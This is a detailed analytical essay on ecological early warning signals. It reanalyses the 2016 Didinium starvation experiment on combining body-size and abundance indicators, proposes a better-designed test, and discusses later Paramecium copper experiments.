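Three highly correlated signals are hardly better than one, and adding more doesn't help much. As n grows, the separation approaches m/√ρ, which is only 1.05m for ρ = 0.9. The lag-1 autocorrelation, the autoregressive coefficient and the return rate have this problem because they all measure the same slowing down. Body size comes from a separate measurement, so its errors should be much less correlated with those of the abundance statistics. They won't be entirely independent, because the researchers measured the same cells they counted, and a sample with few cells gives both a poor count and a poor average size.

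Duplicate signals can also do harm, because they change the weights. If someone adds all three slowing-down statistics to mean size, the index is in effect three parts slowing down and one part size. Suppose slowing down has a strength of 0.5 in a short, noisy record and size has a strength of 1.5. Size alone then separates calm from collapse by 1.5, size plus one slowing-down statistic by 1.41, and size plus three identical ones by only 0.95.

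Even a single, fully independent signal can make an index worse if it is weak. For two independent signals with strengths m₁ and m₂, the sum has a separation of (m₁ + m₂)/√2. This exceeds m₁ only if

m₂ > (√2 − 1)m₁ ≈ 0.41m₁

A second signal is worth adding only if it has more than 41% of the strength of the first. Correlated errors raise this threshold to 73% at ρ = 0.5 and 95% at ρ = 0.9.

Masuda, Aihara and MacLaren (2024), in *Anticipating regime shifts by mixing early warning signals from different nodes*, found the same pattern in models of connected populations or regions, which they call nodes. They estimated each node's variance from 100 samples and measured how well it separated a state far from the tipping point from one closer to it. In a two-node network, the first node had a separation of 2.58. When the second had 1.27 (49% of the first), averaging the two variances raised the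 separation to 2.78. When the second node received twice as much noise, its separation fell to 0.97 (38%), and the average had a separation of 2.12, lower than the first node alone. The loss was this large because the variances were not standardised, so the noisier node also got more weight in the average.

The noisier node had the larger variance, so choosing by signal size alone would have favored it. Masuda and colleagues show that the relative error of an estimated variance depends on the number of samples and not on the node. It is √(2/(L − 1)) for L independent samples, or 14% for 100 samples and 32% for 20. A larger signal therefore has a proportionately larger error. A signal's usefulness depends on how much it changes as the stress increases, compared with that error. Estimating this requires measurements at two or more levels of stress.

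With better weights, adding a signal need never reduce the separation. If the signals are independent and each is weighted in proportion to its strength, the separation is √(m₁² + m₂²), which is never less than m₁. Even a signal with no strength can be useful if its errors are correlated with those of another signal. For example, an abundance signal might have strength 1, while a second quantity does not respond to an approaching collapse but shares most of the first one's errors, with ρ = 0.8. Subtracting 0.8 times the second from the first removes the shared errors and leaves the response, which raises the separation from 1 to 1.67. Adding the two with equal weight would instead lower it from 1 to 0.53.

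Brett and Rohani (2020), in *Dynamical footprints enable detection of disease emergence*, also combined eight statistics of case reports to predict outbreaks. A disease can keep spreading once each patient infects more than one other person on average, and this threshold is also a transcritical bifurcation. They simulated 10,000 epidemics, half of them approaching the threshold, and used a regression to find the weights that best separated the two halves. The weighted sum did better than any single statistic. Three of the eight, the skewness, the kurtosis (how heavy the tails of the distribution are) and the coefficient of variation, did almost as well together as all eight. Yet the kurtosis and the coefficient of variation were the two worst predictors individually. Both got negative weights, whereas a rise in the coefficient of variation always counts towards a warning in the indices for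 *Daphnia* and *Didinium*.

An equal-weight sum cannot use such patterns, but it avoids the errors that come from estimating weights. Brett and Rohani could generate thousands of examples because epidemiologists have a good model of how infections spread. An ecologist with data on two dozen collapses would find weights that partly fit chance features of those collapses. For small samples, equal weights are a sensible choice if the signals are few, measure different things, and none is much weaker than the rest.

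### Sums compared with any-signal and all-signals rules

The analyst could also keep the signals separate and issue a warning when any one of them gives a warning (an any-signal rule) or only when all of them do (an all-signals rule). Suppose three independent signals each detect 60% of collapses and give false alarms in 10% of calm populations. The any-signal rule detects 94% of collapses with a 27% false alarm rate, while the all-signals rule detects 22% with a 0.1% false alarm rate.

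The rules differ in both detection rate and false alarm rate, so those figures do not show which rule is better. The table compares the rules for two kinds of collapse, with thresholds set so that each rule gives false alarms in 10% of calm populations. In one kind, all three signals respond moderately, each with a strength of 1.53 (which corresponds to the 60% above). In the other, one signal responds strongly, with a strength of 3, and the other two do not respond.

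| Rule, at 10% false alarms | All three signals respond moderately | One signal responds strongly |
|---|---|---|
| Sum | 92% detected | 67% detected |
| Any signal | 77% detected | 89% detected |
| All signals | 79% detected | 22% detected |

The sum works best when the signals respond together, because it picks up several small changes that would not be convincing individually. The any-signal rule works best when collapses have different causes and each cause shows up in a different measurement. If a fast poison kills animals without making them smaller, their normal body sizes lower the sum even though the abundance statistics are high. The all-signals rule does badly in that case, because a single unresponsive signal can block the warning.

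The choice therefore depends on what the observer expects. In a starvation experiment, researchers know the stress and have good reason to expect both size and abundance to respond, so adding the signals is appropriate. A manager who does not know what will threaten a population has more reason to check each signal separately, and to raise the individual thresholds to offset the extra false alarms from checking several signals. With three independent signals, keeping the overall false alarm rate at 10% requires a rate of about 3.5% for each, which means raising the threshold from 1.28σ to 1.82σ. Highly correlated signals need a smaller adjustment because they tend to give the same false alarms.

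Whatever rule combines the signals, someone still has to decide how many false alarms are acceptable. Brett and Rohani set their threshold to minimise the sum of the two error rates, which treats a missed outbreak and a false alarm as equally bad. For mumps in England, the method gave a warning about four years before the national outbreak of 2004 and 2005. It also produced many false alarms in individual districts in the years before, because outbreaks were rare, and Brett and Rohani worry that health officials would stop paying attention. A higher threshold removed most of the false alarms but shortened the lead time. They leave the choice of threshold to the health authorities, since missing an outbreak of dengue would be worse than missing one of mumps.

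## The 2016 experiment with starving ciliate predators

To test their index, Clements and Ozgul needed populations that collapsed from a known cause and similar ones that did not. They filled 60 plastic tubes with 10 ml of sterile Chalkley's medium, a weak salt solution, and put about 300 *Paramecium caudatum* and three *Didinium nasutum* into each. Every 24 hours they added about 300 more *Paramecium*. Preliminary trials had shown that the *Didinium* could readily eat that many in a day, so prey did not accumulate and the daily ration determined the food supply.

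The researchers left the tubes unsampled for six days while the predators multiplied to about five per millilitre, or fifty per tube. *Didinium* never established itself in several tubes, which left 37 populations. From then on, they removed 1 ml from each tube every day and counted the *Didinium* in it under a microscope. They then measured the width of each cell with an imaging flow cytometer, a machine that photographs cells as they flow past a camera. They chose width because *Didinium* is roughly cylindrical, so its width looks the same whichever way the cell is turned. They discarded the sample to make room for the next ration and topped up the tube with fresh medium.

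Removing a tenth of the liquid each day also removed about a tenth of the predators, so a population had to grow by about 11% a day to maintain its numbers. The controls had the same losses, so sampling cannot explain why only the starving populations died out, but it probably made those populations collapse sooner than the food shortage alone would have.

Clements and Ozgul assigned 15 tubes to each of four treatments. The populations appeared to have settled by day 12, and the starvation began on day 18.

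| Treatment | Populations established | Daily ration from day 18 | Ration reaches zero |
|---|---|---|---|
| Constant (controls) | 11 | 300 *Paramecium* | Never |
| Slow | 8 | Falls by 15 a day | Day 38 |
| Medium | 9 | Falls by 20 a day | Day 33 |
| Fast | 9 | Falls by 30 a day | Day 28 |

The researchers considered a population extinct once two daily samples in a row contained no *Didinium*. This can be slightly premature, because with ten cells left in the tube, a 1 ml sample contains none 35% of the time, and two samples in a row both contain none 12% of the time. By day 45 all the starving populations were extinct by this rule, and the experiment ended.

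Populations died out soonest when food declined fastest. Mean width also changed fastest in those populations, while the spread of widths grew most under slow starvation. This fits the earlier argument about random captures, because populations that starve slowly spend more days at intermediate rations, when some cells still catch prey and others don't.

### Dating the tipping point

Clements and Ozgul measured how long before the tipping point, rather than before extinction, a warning came. Since nobody can observe a tipping point directly, they inferred it from the population's realised growth rate, which is its abundance on one day divided by its abundance the day before. A population shrinks when this rate is below 1. Rates calculated from small samples fluctuate a lot, so they smoothed them with loess, which fits a local regression around each point. Following Drake and Griffen's *Daphnia*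 study, they recorded the tipping point as the first time the smoothed rate fell below 1 and stayed there until extinction. Only 16 of the 26 starving populations met this condition, and Clements and Ozgul analysed those 16 with the ten controls that did not appear to tip.

The rule can place the tipping point too early. In the logistic model with a fixed strength of crowding, the carrying capacity falls along with r, so a population starts to shrink while r is still above zero.

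Counting error can make the estimated start of a decline too late. Suppose a steady population has an expected count of five every day. If we leave out the rare days with a count of zero, the average ratio of one day's count to the previous day's is about 1.29, not 1, because an unusually low count in the denominator produces a very large ratio. Smoothing these ratios makes the steady population seem to grow by 29% a day. In a declining population, the same bias means the smoothed rate may not drop below 1 until the decline is well under way.

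In the fast treatment, the assigned tipping points were probably too late. Clements and Ozgul used no counts from before day 12, and they analysed the last 20 counts before each tipping point. If every series had 20 counts, no tipping point can fall before day 31. But the fast ration reached zero on day 28, and predators without food cannot replace their losses for long. The growth rate r must have dropped below zero by about then, about three days before the earliest possible assigned date. Lead times in this treatment are therefore probably a few days too long.

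The researchers cut every series to 20 counts to compare them fairly, since an index has more chances to cross a threshold in a longer record. For the controls, they used days 12 to 32. The controls survived for almost two weeks after day 32, so any warning from days 12 to 32 was false.

The cut also shortens the calm period that a running score needs as a baseline. A population that tipped on day 31 has six counts from before the starvation began, but one that tipped on day 38 has none, so its baseline consists entirely of days when the ration was already falling. The effect on the baseline is limited because a slowly starving tube still got about 240 *Paramecium* on its fifth day of reduced rations, or nearly five for each *Didinium* at the usual density.

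### Accuracy at the two thresholds

Each of the seven signals can be in or out of an index, which gives 2⁷ − 1 = 127 possible indices, excluding the empty one. The researchers compared all of them: seven single signals, 21 pairs, 35 triples, 35 sets of four, 21 of five, seven of six and one with all seven.

Clements and Ozgul rated each index by its normalised metric score, the proportion of true positives minus the proportion of false positives. A perfect index scores 1, and an index that always warns or never warns scores 0. The score weights missed collapses and false alarms equally, as Brett and Rohani did when they set their threshold for disease outbreaks.

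The best indices scored about 0.7 in the slow treatment and 0.6 in the fast one. Clements and Ozgul report that forecasts were more accurate under slower starvation, but that the differences between treatments were not large. The 0.1 gap is smaller than the effect of a single population on either group's score.

The threshold made a much bigger difference. At 1σ, more than half of the controls gave false alarms. An index with that many false alarms cannot score above 0.5 even if it detects every collapse, so the indices that scored 0.6 and 0.7 must have given fewer. At 2σ, the false positive rate dropped to about 10%, while the best indices still detected up to 65% of the collapses.

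An index with these rates, 65% true positives and 10% false positives, would be only moderately useful to a manager. In the earlier example, where five of every hundred monitored populations are about to collapse, it would give about three true alarms and nine or ten false ones. Roughly one alarm in four would be real, and the index would miss about two of the five collapses.

The evidence for measuring size comes mainly from the stricter threshold, 2σ, where adding size both reduced false alarms and increased the number of collapses detected. At 1σ, indices with and without size had similar false positive rates. Those with size tended to give earlier warnings, but this was true of false warnings as well as true ones. In the medium treatment, the return rate alone was the most accurate index at 1σ.

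### Which signals the best indices contained

The most accurate index combined the coefficient of variation of abundance with the mean and standard deviation of body size. Its accuracy also varied relatively little between the three starvation treatments. It did not include autocorrelation or the other statistics that most directly measure slow recovery. The coefficient of variation rises when abundance falls and when samples get smaller, even if recovery has not slowed. The index therefore gives a warning when cells become fewer, smaller and more varied in size. A starving population would plausibly change in these ways, but the index's success is not evidence that critical slowing down caused the warning.

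To show the value of size more generally, Clements and Ozgul looked at the 20 highest-scoring indices at each threshold, averaged over the treatments. About 60% of them (12) included size information at 1σ, and 85% (17) did at 2σ. But 96 of the 127 possible indices contain the mean size, the spread of size, or both, so 20 indices picked at random would include about 15 of these. The 1σ count is therefore lower than chance would give, and the 2σ count is only slightly higher.

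The table shows how often each signal appears in the 20 best indices that Clements and Ozgul list. Each signal is in 64 of the 127 indices, so it would appear about ten times in a random 20.

| Signal | In the best 20 at 1σ | In the best 20 at 2σ |
|---|---|---|
| Mean size | 9 | 17 |
| Spread of size | 9 | 9 |
| Coefficient of variation | 16 | 11 |
| Return rate | 16 | 0 |
| Autoregressive coefficient | 9 | 9 |
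| Lag-1 autocorrelation | 2 | 6 |
| Density ratio | 7 | 5 |

At 2σ, mean size appears in all 17 indices that include size information, far more often than expected by chance. The spread of size appears about as often as expected by chance at both thresholds, although it is part of the best-performing index. If a manager can add only one measurement, this result suggests choosing the animals' average width.

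The return rate is in 16 of the best 20 indices at 1σ and in none of the best 20 at 2σ. It equals 1/a, so it changes sharply when a noisy estimate of a is close to zero. For example, an a of 0.05 gives a return rate of 20, and an a of −0.05 gives −20. One such jump early in the record inflates the index's running standard deviation, which may keep the index from reaching 2σ for the rest of the series.

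The lag-1 autocorrelation and the autoregressive coefficient estimate the same quantity, yet at 1σ one appears twice and the other nine times. The ranking must therefore depend heavily on estimation details or chance, so small differences in rank mean little.

The 2σ ranking also complicates the claim that combining size with abundance is what matters. The second-best index used only mean size and its spread, and the coefficient of variation of abundance alone came seventh. Mean size and autocorrelation, each alone, were also in the top 20, although only seven of the 127 indices consist of a single signal. Clements and Ozgul conclude that composite indices perform significantly better than single indicators. Their ranking supports this for the best index, but many indices that combined several signals did worse than one well-chosen signal. In a later paper, *Weighted trait-abundance early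 warning signals better predict population collapse*, Clements, van de Pol and Ozgul replaced equal weights with weights that depend on the quality of the data.

### How early the warnings came

At the 1σ threshold, the earliest warnings came 16 days before the tipping point, which is about as early as the method allows in a record of 20 counts. An index of mean size alone cannot pass 1σ before the fourth count, 16 days before the twentieth, and an index that includes the coefficient of variation cannot pass it before the fifth. The 16-day lead therefore depends more on the length of the record than on the ciliates.

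Starvation cannot have caused all such early warnings. Every tube was still receiving its full ration 16 days before a tipping point on day 32, and a slowly starving tube was still receiving about 270 *Paramecium*, 90% of the normal amount, 16 days before a tipping point on day 36. More than half of the controls also gave warnings at 1σ, so many of the earliest warnings were probably due to chance.

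At 2σ, Clements and Ozgul give the longest lead time as 11 days in their discussion and 10 days in their conclusion. Both figures are close to the maximum of 12 or 13 days that a 20-count record allows at this threshold. The warning came later in other populations, and at least 35% had none before the tipping point.

The researchers also label the time axis in their chart of warnings as days before extinction, but in the text they count days before the bifurcation. The text is probably right, since the series they analysed end at the tipping point. A manager would then have somewhat longer than ten days before the last animal died, but might have less time to prevent the collapse, because the population stops replacing its losses at the tipping point. The experiment does not show whether ten days would have been enough, since none of the starving tubes got its food back after a warning.

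Clements and Ozgul equate the ten days with about 20 generations, based on a 1979 study of *Didinium*. Arkilanian and colleagues use a two-day generation time from a 1926 source, which would make the ten days five generations and cut the equivalent warning for a long-lived species to a quarter. Starving cells divide less often than well-fed ones, so five may be closer to the actual number of generations in the tubes.

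### The researchers' caveats

Clements and Ozgul call their result preliminary because their data do not necessarily represent all population crashes or regime shifts. They recommend the best-performing combination for time series about as long as theirs, but a fixed 2σ threshold does not suit much longer ones. As a next step, they propose testing which combinations still work with noisy survey data and in more complex systems.

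They also expect size to help less when size changes less. They say indices that included size did relatively well because both the mean and the spread of size changed markedly in the *Didinium* cultures.

The experimenters are also unsure what kind of tipping point the populations passed. They think it was probably transcritical, with the population dwindling to extinction. But *Didinium* may need a minimum density of prey, below which Allee effects make the population crash. If so, the populations in some of the tubes went through a fold bifurcation. The experiment therefore does not show how well the index works before each kind of tipping point separately.

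The researchers support wider use of the method with evidence from outside the laboratory. Horses in Alaska shrank rapidly before they went extinct in the Pleistocene, and body size has also shifted before large collapses of harvested populations. These cases make it more plausible that changes in body size can be a warning sign in nature. However, they all ended in collapse, so they cannot show how often animals shrink without a collapse following.

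### A misreported result

Later accounts of the experiment are not always reliable. A University of Bristol blog post about a talk by Clements reports that a sharp decline in mean body size preceded the collapse of stressed *Didinium* populations, which agrees with the paper. In their 2026 review, Alvarez-Martinez and Miramontes credit Clements and Ozgul with a study of grassland herbivores in which a decrease in the variance of body size preceded collapse. The order of their reference list suggests that they are citing the 2016 paper.

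The experiment in that paper was on *Didinium*, a predator kept in plastic tubes, not on herbivores or grassland. Its spread of sizes rose rather than fell, most of all under slow starvation. Neither the paper's abstract nor the one Clements and Ozgul submitted for a conference talk in August 2016 names the organism, which may have contributed to the mistake.

The error matters because the review uses it to support its argument that a population of similar-sized individuals is less resilient. That may be true of some species, but the 2016 experiment is not evidence for it. The 2016 index counts a growing spread of sizes towards a warning, but a manager who relied on the review would count it against one. If a population starved as the *Didinium* did, the growing spread would then lower the manager's index as the collapse approached.

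## How far the 2016 result can be trusted

Clements and Ozgul found body size in most of their best warning indices and concluded that measuring size improves prediction. That conclusion follows only if the populations they analysed are a fair sample of those they starved, and if there are enough of them to rank 127 indices. Size must also appear among the best indices more often than it would by chance, and the ranking must hold in new populations. The paper gives no confidence intervals for its detection and false alarm rates and no comparison with chance, but a reader can calculate both from its numbers.

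### The populations left out

Losing the 23 tubes in which *Didinium* never established itself is harmless, because the treatments did not differ until day 18. Leaving out the ten starving populations that did not meet the growth-rate rule is a bigger problem, because they also died out.

| Treatment | Populations established | Populations analysed | Effect of one population on the treatment's warning rate |
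|---|---|---|---|
| Constant (controls) | 11 | 10 | 10 percentage points |
| Slow | 8 | 5 | 20 percentage points |
| Medium | 9 | 4 | 25 percentage points |
| Fast | 9 | 7 | 14 percentage points |

Clements and Ozgul dropped more than half of the medium-treatment populations from their analysis. They blame counting error, since they counted only a tenth of each tube and noisy counts can hide a decline. They also dropped one control because it seemed to pass a tipping point despite a full ration. In total, their growth-rate rule was wrong for 11 of 37 tubes. It missed 10 of the 26 populations that starved to death and flagged one of the 11 that had plenty of food. The same rule set the dates that the indices had to predict, so its errors carry over into their scores.

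Boettiger and Hastings (2012), in *Early Warning Signals and the Prosecutor's Fallacy*, showed how selecting cases after the fact can mislead. They simulated 1,000 populations under constant conditions, with an Allee threshold below which a population dies out, and 266 collapsed by chance. Variance and autocorrelation rose before these collapses more often than in a random sample of the simulations, although no population was approaching a bifurcation. A chance collapse requires a quick run of losses, which raises both statistics. Boettiger and Hastings add that a replicated experiment avoids this problem because it supplies a complete sample rather than cases picked from history.

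The starved *Didinium* did not collapse by chance, so most of this objection doesn't apply to them. But the 16 populations are only part of the original sample, and the researchers selected them using the same counts that supply five of the seven signals. This may have helped the abundance signals more than size, since it kept the tubes with the clearest fall in numbers. The only way to find out is to score the ten excluded populations. At the 2σ threshold, the best indices detected up to 65% of the collapses, or about ten of 16. Including the other ten populations would put such an index's detection rate between 38%, if it missed them all, and 77%, if it detected them all.

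The analysis also relied on information that a manager would not have. Each starving series is the 20 counts before the tipping point, so the researchers had to know when a population tipped to decide where its record began. A running score depends on its starting day, and a manager has to start whenever monitoring starts. Choosing records this way also meant comparing cultures of different ages. The control records run from day 12 to day 32, while a population that tipped on day 38 contributes days 19 to 38. If cell size or abundance drifts as a culture ages, some of the difference between the groups comes from age, not hunger. The controls lived until day 45, so the researchers could have compared each starving tube with controls from the same days.

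### Ten controls and sixteen collapses

With ten controls, a false alarm rate of about 10% means one false alarm, and the exact 95% confidence interval runs from 0.3% to 45%. If five of every hundred monitored populations are about to collapse, a manager using the index could see anywhere from almost no false alarms to more than forty per hundred populations. Even if none of the ten controls had raised a false alarm, the interval would extend to 31%. The detection rate of ten in 16 is also uncertain, with an interval from 35% to 85%.

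These intervals are wide enough to cover most of the differences between indices. An index with one false alarm and ten detected collapses scores 0.53, with a standard error of about 0.15. Detecting one collapse fewer lowers the score by 0.06. Because the indices are tested on the same 26 populations, comparisons between them are somewhat more precise than the intervals suggest, but a lead of one or two tubes is still very weak evidence that one index is better.

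Clements and Ozgul ran into noisy controls again later that year in *Rate of forcing and the forecastability of critical transitions* (2016). They simulated populations at 11 speeds of deterioration, including zero, with 100 runs at each speed. Under constant conditions, the abundance statistics should have had no trend. They had none on average, but the trends in individual runs scattered widely on both sides of zero, and much more widely when the researchers cut all the records to the same length. Clements and Ozgul warn that true and false alarms may be hard to tell apart in practice. Their shortened records still had about 240 points, 12 times as many as the record for each *Didinium* population.

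### What the list of winners contains

By chance, about 15 of the best 20 indices at each threshold would include size. The actual counts were 12 at 1σ and 17 at 2σ. A random draw would contain 17 or more about 22% of the time, so even the 2σ result is weak evidence that size helps.

A fairer comparison sorts the indices by the kinds of signal they contain. The five abundance statistics make 31 combinations. Each can be used alone, with mean size, with the spread of size, or with both. That gives four groups of 31 indices, plus three indices that use no abundance data. A random sample of 20 indices would include about five from each group of 31.

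| Signals in the index | Possible indices | In the best 20 at 1σ | In the best 20 at 2σ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Abundance only | 31 | 8 | 3 |
| Abundance and mean size | 31 | 3 | 7 |
| Abundance and spread of size | 31 | 3 | 0 |
| Abundance, mean size and spread | 31 | 6 | 8 |
| Size only | 3 | 0 | 2 |

At 1σ, the group without size data has the most entries in the top 20. At 2σ, the two groups with mean size do clearly better than abundance alone, while adding only the spread of size seems to make an index worse. The claim that size improves prediction therefore holds for only one threshold and one of the two size measures. Two of the three indices that use only size are in the top 20 at 2σ, a much higher proportion than in any other group. This suggests that mean size is a good signal, but not that it needs to be combined with abundance statistics.

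If the top 20 indices at 2σ were a random draw, 17 or more of them would contain mean size only about once in 1,600 draws. But this number exaggerates the evidence, because the indices are not independent tests. If a signal happens to work well in these 26 populations, it improves every index that contains it.

The ranking is unstable, as the coefficient of variation shows. At 1σ, adding mean size moves it from eleventh place to first. At 2σ, the same addition moves it from seventh place to seventeenth, one place below mean size alone, but adding the spread as well moves it to first. No theory of starvation predicts this pattern, and differences of one or two populations could easily produce it.

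The researchers' other evidence for size at 2σ is a chart of warnings over time, in which the indices that include size have fewer false alarms and more true ones. The chart shows the five best indices at each threshold, and eight of these ten include size. The other two were among the five best at 1σ, but both contain the return rate, which appears in none of the 20 best indices at 2σ. The chart omits the best index without size at 2σ, which is the coefficient of variation alone. At that threshold, it therefore compares the indices that include size with only two weak ones that don't, and a fair comparison would probably show a smaller advantage.

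### Choosing the winner on the same data

Boettiger's objection to how Drake and Griffen chose their method applies more strongly here. Clements and Ozgul scored 127 indices at two thresholds each, or 254 combinations, on 26 populations, then reported the best combination's score on those same populations.

The best of many indices can score well partly by luck. Suppose a useless index gives a warning in 30% of populations, whether or not they are about to collapse. Its true score is 0, but with 16 collapses and ten controls its measured score has a standard deviation of about 0.18. The best of ten such indices with independent errors would score about 0.3 on average, and the best of 127 would score about 0.5. The real indices draw on only seven signals, three of which are nearly identical, so 0.3 is the better guide. An index that detects 65% of collapses with 10% false alarms scores 0.55,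 which is more than luck alone would usually produce. Some of that score is probably still luck, so the index would probably do worse on new populations.

Clements and Ozgul published their data and code, so anyone could estimate the size of this effect without a new experiment by leaving out one population, choosing the best index using the other 25, checking whether it classifies the missing one correctly, and repeating this for all 26. Three later papers, all co-authored by Clements, reused the data, but none made this check. Two analysed only the starving populations, so they could not count false alarms.

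The third is the 2018 preprint on weighted indices, in which Clements and colleagues report improving accuracy by more than 60%. They suggest giving more weight to the better data, for instance to body size when a survey covers only a small part of a species' range. In the test, however, they chose the weights by how well they performed. They took the best-performing index from 2016, gave each of its three signals a weight from 1 to 10, and tried all 1,000 combinations on the same *Didinium* populations. Some combinations, such as 1:1:1 and 2:2:2, give the same index, so only 841 were distinct.

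The largest gain, 62.5%, came in the medium treatment. If Clements and colleagues used the same four starving populations and ten controls as in 2016, only a few scores are possible, and the only two that differ by exactly 62.5% are 0.40 and 0.65. A score of 0.65 means three detected collapses and one false alarm, and 0.40 most likely means two detected collapses and one false alarm. Four detected collapses and six false alarms would also give 0.40, but so many false alarms are unlikely at 2σ. The improvement of more than 60% is therefore probably one more detected collapse, found by trying 841 weightings.

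When the researchers pooled the three treatments, they chose weights of 4 for the coefficient of variation, 7 for the spread of size and 4 for mean size, but the gain over equal weights was not large. These weights matched the best ones under fast starvation but did worse than equal weights under slow starvation. The emphasis on spread is also odd, because no index with the spread but without mean size reached the top 20 at 2σ in 2016. Clements and colleagues suggest that the right weights depend on how fast conditions worsen. That may be true, but a manager rarely knows the speed in advance, and the study had too few populations to separate an effect of speed from chance.

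### The comparison with a falling count

A manager who counts a threatened species every year would first check whether the numbers are falling. None of the seven signals measures this. The index includes mean size as a simple level that should fall, but includes abundance only through statistics about its fluctuations. One of these, the coefficient of variation, also responds to a decline, but mixes it with changes in the spread. So the experiment compares a trend in size with fluctuations in numbers, and size may have performed better partly because it was the only simple trend tested. Arkilanian and colleagues did not fill this gap, because they removed the trend from the abundance counts before calculating their statistics, as is usual in tests for critical slowing down.

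A falling count might also give a useful early warning. A drop in the average count from 5 to 2.5 would hardly stand out in a single day's sample, where the sampling error is about 2.1. Averaging over five days reduces the error to about 0.95, so the drop is then 2.6 times the error. A 20% loss of cell width is three times the error in a single day's sample. Size would probably give the earlier warning if the cells shrink that much, but its lead over a five-day average count could be small, and Baruah and colleagues found that numbers usually fell first under fast starvation.

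Adding the count as an eighth signal would not be a fair comparison either. Under the 2016 rule, the tipping point is the day when numbers start their final fall, so a warning based on falling numbers can hardly come before it. The comparison only makes sense for a later event, such as extinction or a drop below some fixed number of individuals, which managers usually care about more.

### The part that survives

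The best reason to trust mean size as a warning is biological and does not depend on the ranking. Before fitting any models, Clements and Ozgul expected starving cells to get smaller, because underfed cells grow less between divisions, and the cells did get smaller. That reasoning applies to new populations as much as to the original 16. It also explains why mean size could do well at 2σ without abundance statistics.

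Arkilanian and colleagues provide some further support for size alone, but from the same *Didinium* populations. In slowly starving populations with fewer than five generations of data, mean size gave a warning by itself but not when combined with autocorrelation, as one would expect from adding a weak signal in a short record. The *Paramecium* experiment in *Multivariate signals of population collapse* supports size as a signal in a different species, but only under gradual pollution. Populations suddenly exposed to predators did not show the same sequence of changes.

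In *From patterns to predictions*, Boettiger and Hastings argue that truly generic warning signals are unlikely to exist and that researchers should study the transitions of particular systems. The 2016 result fits this view. Body size makes sense as a signal for starvation because starvation affects size. But the same argument limits how widely the result applies, since a manager would need a similar reason to use body size for each new species and threat.

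The claim that size and abundance together beat either alone has much weaker support. The winning index got only one or a few more tubes right than an index using size alone, and it was chosen using the same data on which the two were compared. The signals may well complement each other, but the experiment was too small to show it.

### A fair test

A better experiment would fix the index before anyone starts a culture. The obvious candidate is the index that performed best in 2016, with equal weights and a 2σ threshold. The researchers would also have to fix the software, the number of early counts to ignore and the rules for missing data, because these choices affect when an index crosses its threshold. They would decide in advance to compare the index with mean size alone, the coefficient of variation alone and a smoothed count. Counts and sizes would need to be standardised in the same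 way so that the method favours neither.

The analysis in a new test would include every population that establishes itself, and the aim would be to predict extinction. The index would start on the same day in every tube and run until it gave a warning or the experiment ended, so no one would need to know the tipping point in advance. Since the 2016 researchers counted *Didinium* by eye, whoever counts them in the new test should not know which tubes are starving.

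Besides the well-fed tubes, a useful second set of controls would be hungry but viable populations on a constant reduced ration. These would help check that the index detects an approaching collapse and not just hunger. With 50 controls of each kind, five false alarms in one set would give a 95% interval of 3% to 22% for its false-alarm rate, compared with 0.3% to 45% for one false alarm in ten controls.

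The number of starving populations needed depends on how large a difference matters. Suppose the combined index detects 65% of collapses, mean size alone detects 50%, and the two disagree on a quarter of the populations. The researchers would need to test both indices on about 85 collapsing populations to have an 80% chance of finding this difference at the usual 5% significance level. With the 100 controls, that makes 185 populations, and at the 2016 rate of establishment they would have to start about 300 tubes to get them. That would take a lot of daily counting, but it is feasible in a microcosm laboratory.

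The treatments should again cover several speeds of starvation, and the researchers should analyse the records both at equal length and in full, because Clements and Ozgul found in simulations that this choice can reverse the result. With equal-length records, most abundance signals were stronger under fast deterioration, because a fast stress pushes the population further within the same number of counts. With full records, most were stronger under slow deterioration, because a population that collapses slowly leaves more data. Equal-length records are closer to the situation of a manager who has a fixed number of past surveys, and full records to that of a manager who can keep monitoring until the collapse.

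The results should list detections, false alarms and lead times separately for each index. If mean size alone does as well as the combined index, a manager can leave out the abundance statistics but would still want the counts, since the number of animals left determines how urgent a warning is.

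## Tests in polluted cultures, whale catches, fish stocks and lakes

Since the 2016 experiment, researchers have tested early warning signals on other species, stresses and kinds of data. Most of these tests differ too much from that experiment to confirm or refute its best index, but they are more useful for judging the wider claim that combining different kinds of measurements makes a warning earlier or more reliable.

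### The order of signals under copper

Cerini and colleagues designed their *Paramecium* experiment to test whether the signs of a collapse come in a fixed order. They expected that, as stress grew, the cells' behaviour would change first, then their bodies, then the abundance statistics, and finally abundance itself.

Researchers put about 60 cells of *Paramecium caudatum* into each of 30 small dishes and let the cultures grow for two weeks. Ten dishes then served as controls. Ten received copper sulfate, which poisons ciliates, in doses that increased daily. The other ten each received five ciliate-eating flatworms. A camera on a robotic gantry filmed every dish for 12 seconds every three hours, about eight times per generation, and software counted the cells and measured their speed and length. Filming removes no organisms, whereas the daily samples in 2016 took a tenth of each population.

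The researchers defined collapse as a fall below 10% of the abundance a culture had reached after its first ten days. They excluded one control that collapsed for unknown reasons and two cultures that survived the flatworms, which left 27 cultures.

They dated the changes under copper in two ways. First, they fitted smooth curves to the copper cultures and the controls, and noted when the 95% confidence bands of the two curves stopped overlapping. Second, they fitted two straight lines joined at a bend to each culture's record, and took the bend as the date of the change. This method needs no controls. The table gives the dates in generations of about 23 hours, counted from the start of the copper treatment.

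| Change | Smooth curves compared with controls | Lines with one bend |
|---|---|---|
| Cells slow down | 3.18 | 2.78 |
| Cells get shorter | 3.96 | 3.12 |
| Coefficient of variation of abundance rises | About 4.2 | Not dated |
| Abundance falls | 4.83 | 5.95 |
| Collapse | 5.34 | Not dated |

With the first method, the changes came in the expected order. Swimming speed gave a signal about one generation before the coefficient of variation, but cell length was only about a quarter of a generation ahead, or two films, so most of the extra warning time came from behaviour rather than body size. The comparison also puts the coefficient of variation at a disadvantage. The researchers measured speed and length separately in each film, but they calculated the coefficient of variation over a moving window that covered half the record, so it responded slowly to new counts.

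The second method gave the same order, but its dates are less convincing. It puts the change in abundance at 5.95 generations, after the cultures had collapsed according to the first method. A likely reason is that abundance fell steeply and then levelled off near zero, and a line with one bend can fit such a record best by bending at the bottom of the fall. If so, this method's leads of about three generations for speed and length are too long. The bends for speed and length are also only about eight hours apart, and their uncertainty intervals overlap almost completely, so this method gives little evidence of which changed first.

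The lead times also depend on how fast the researchers added copper. The first dose brought the concentration to 5% of a level that had proved lethal in earlier tests, and each later dose was larger than the one before by that same amount. If the copper accumulated in the water, it reached 50% of the lethal level with the fourth dose, at about the time the cells slowed down, and 105% with the sixth, at about the time the cultures collapsed. A slower schedule would probably have given a longer warning.

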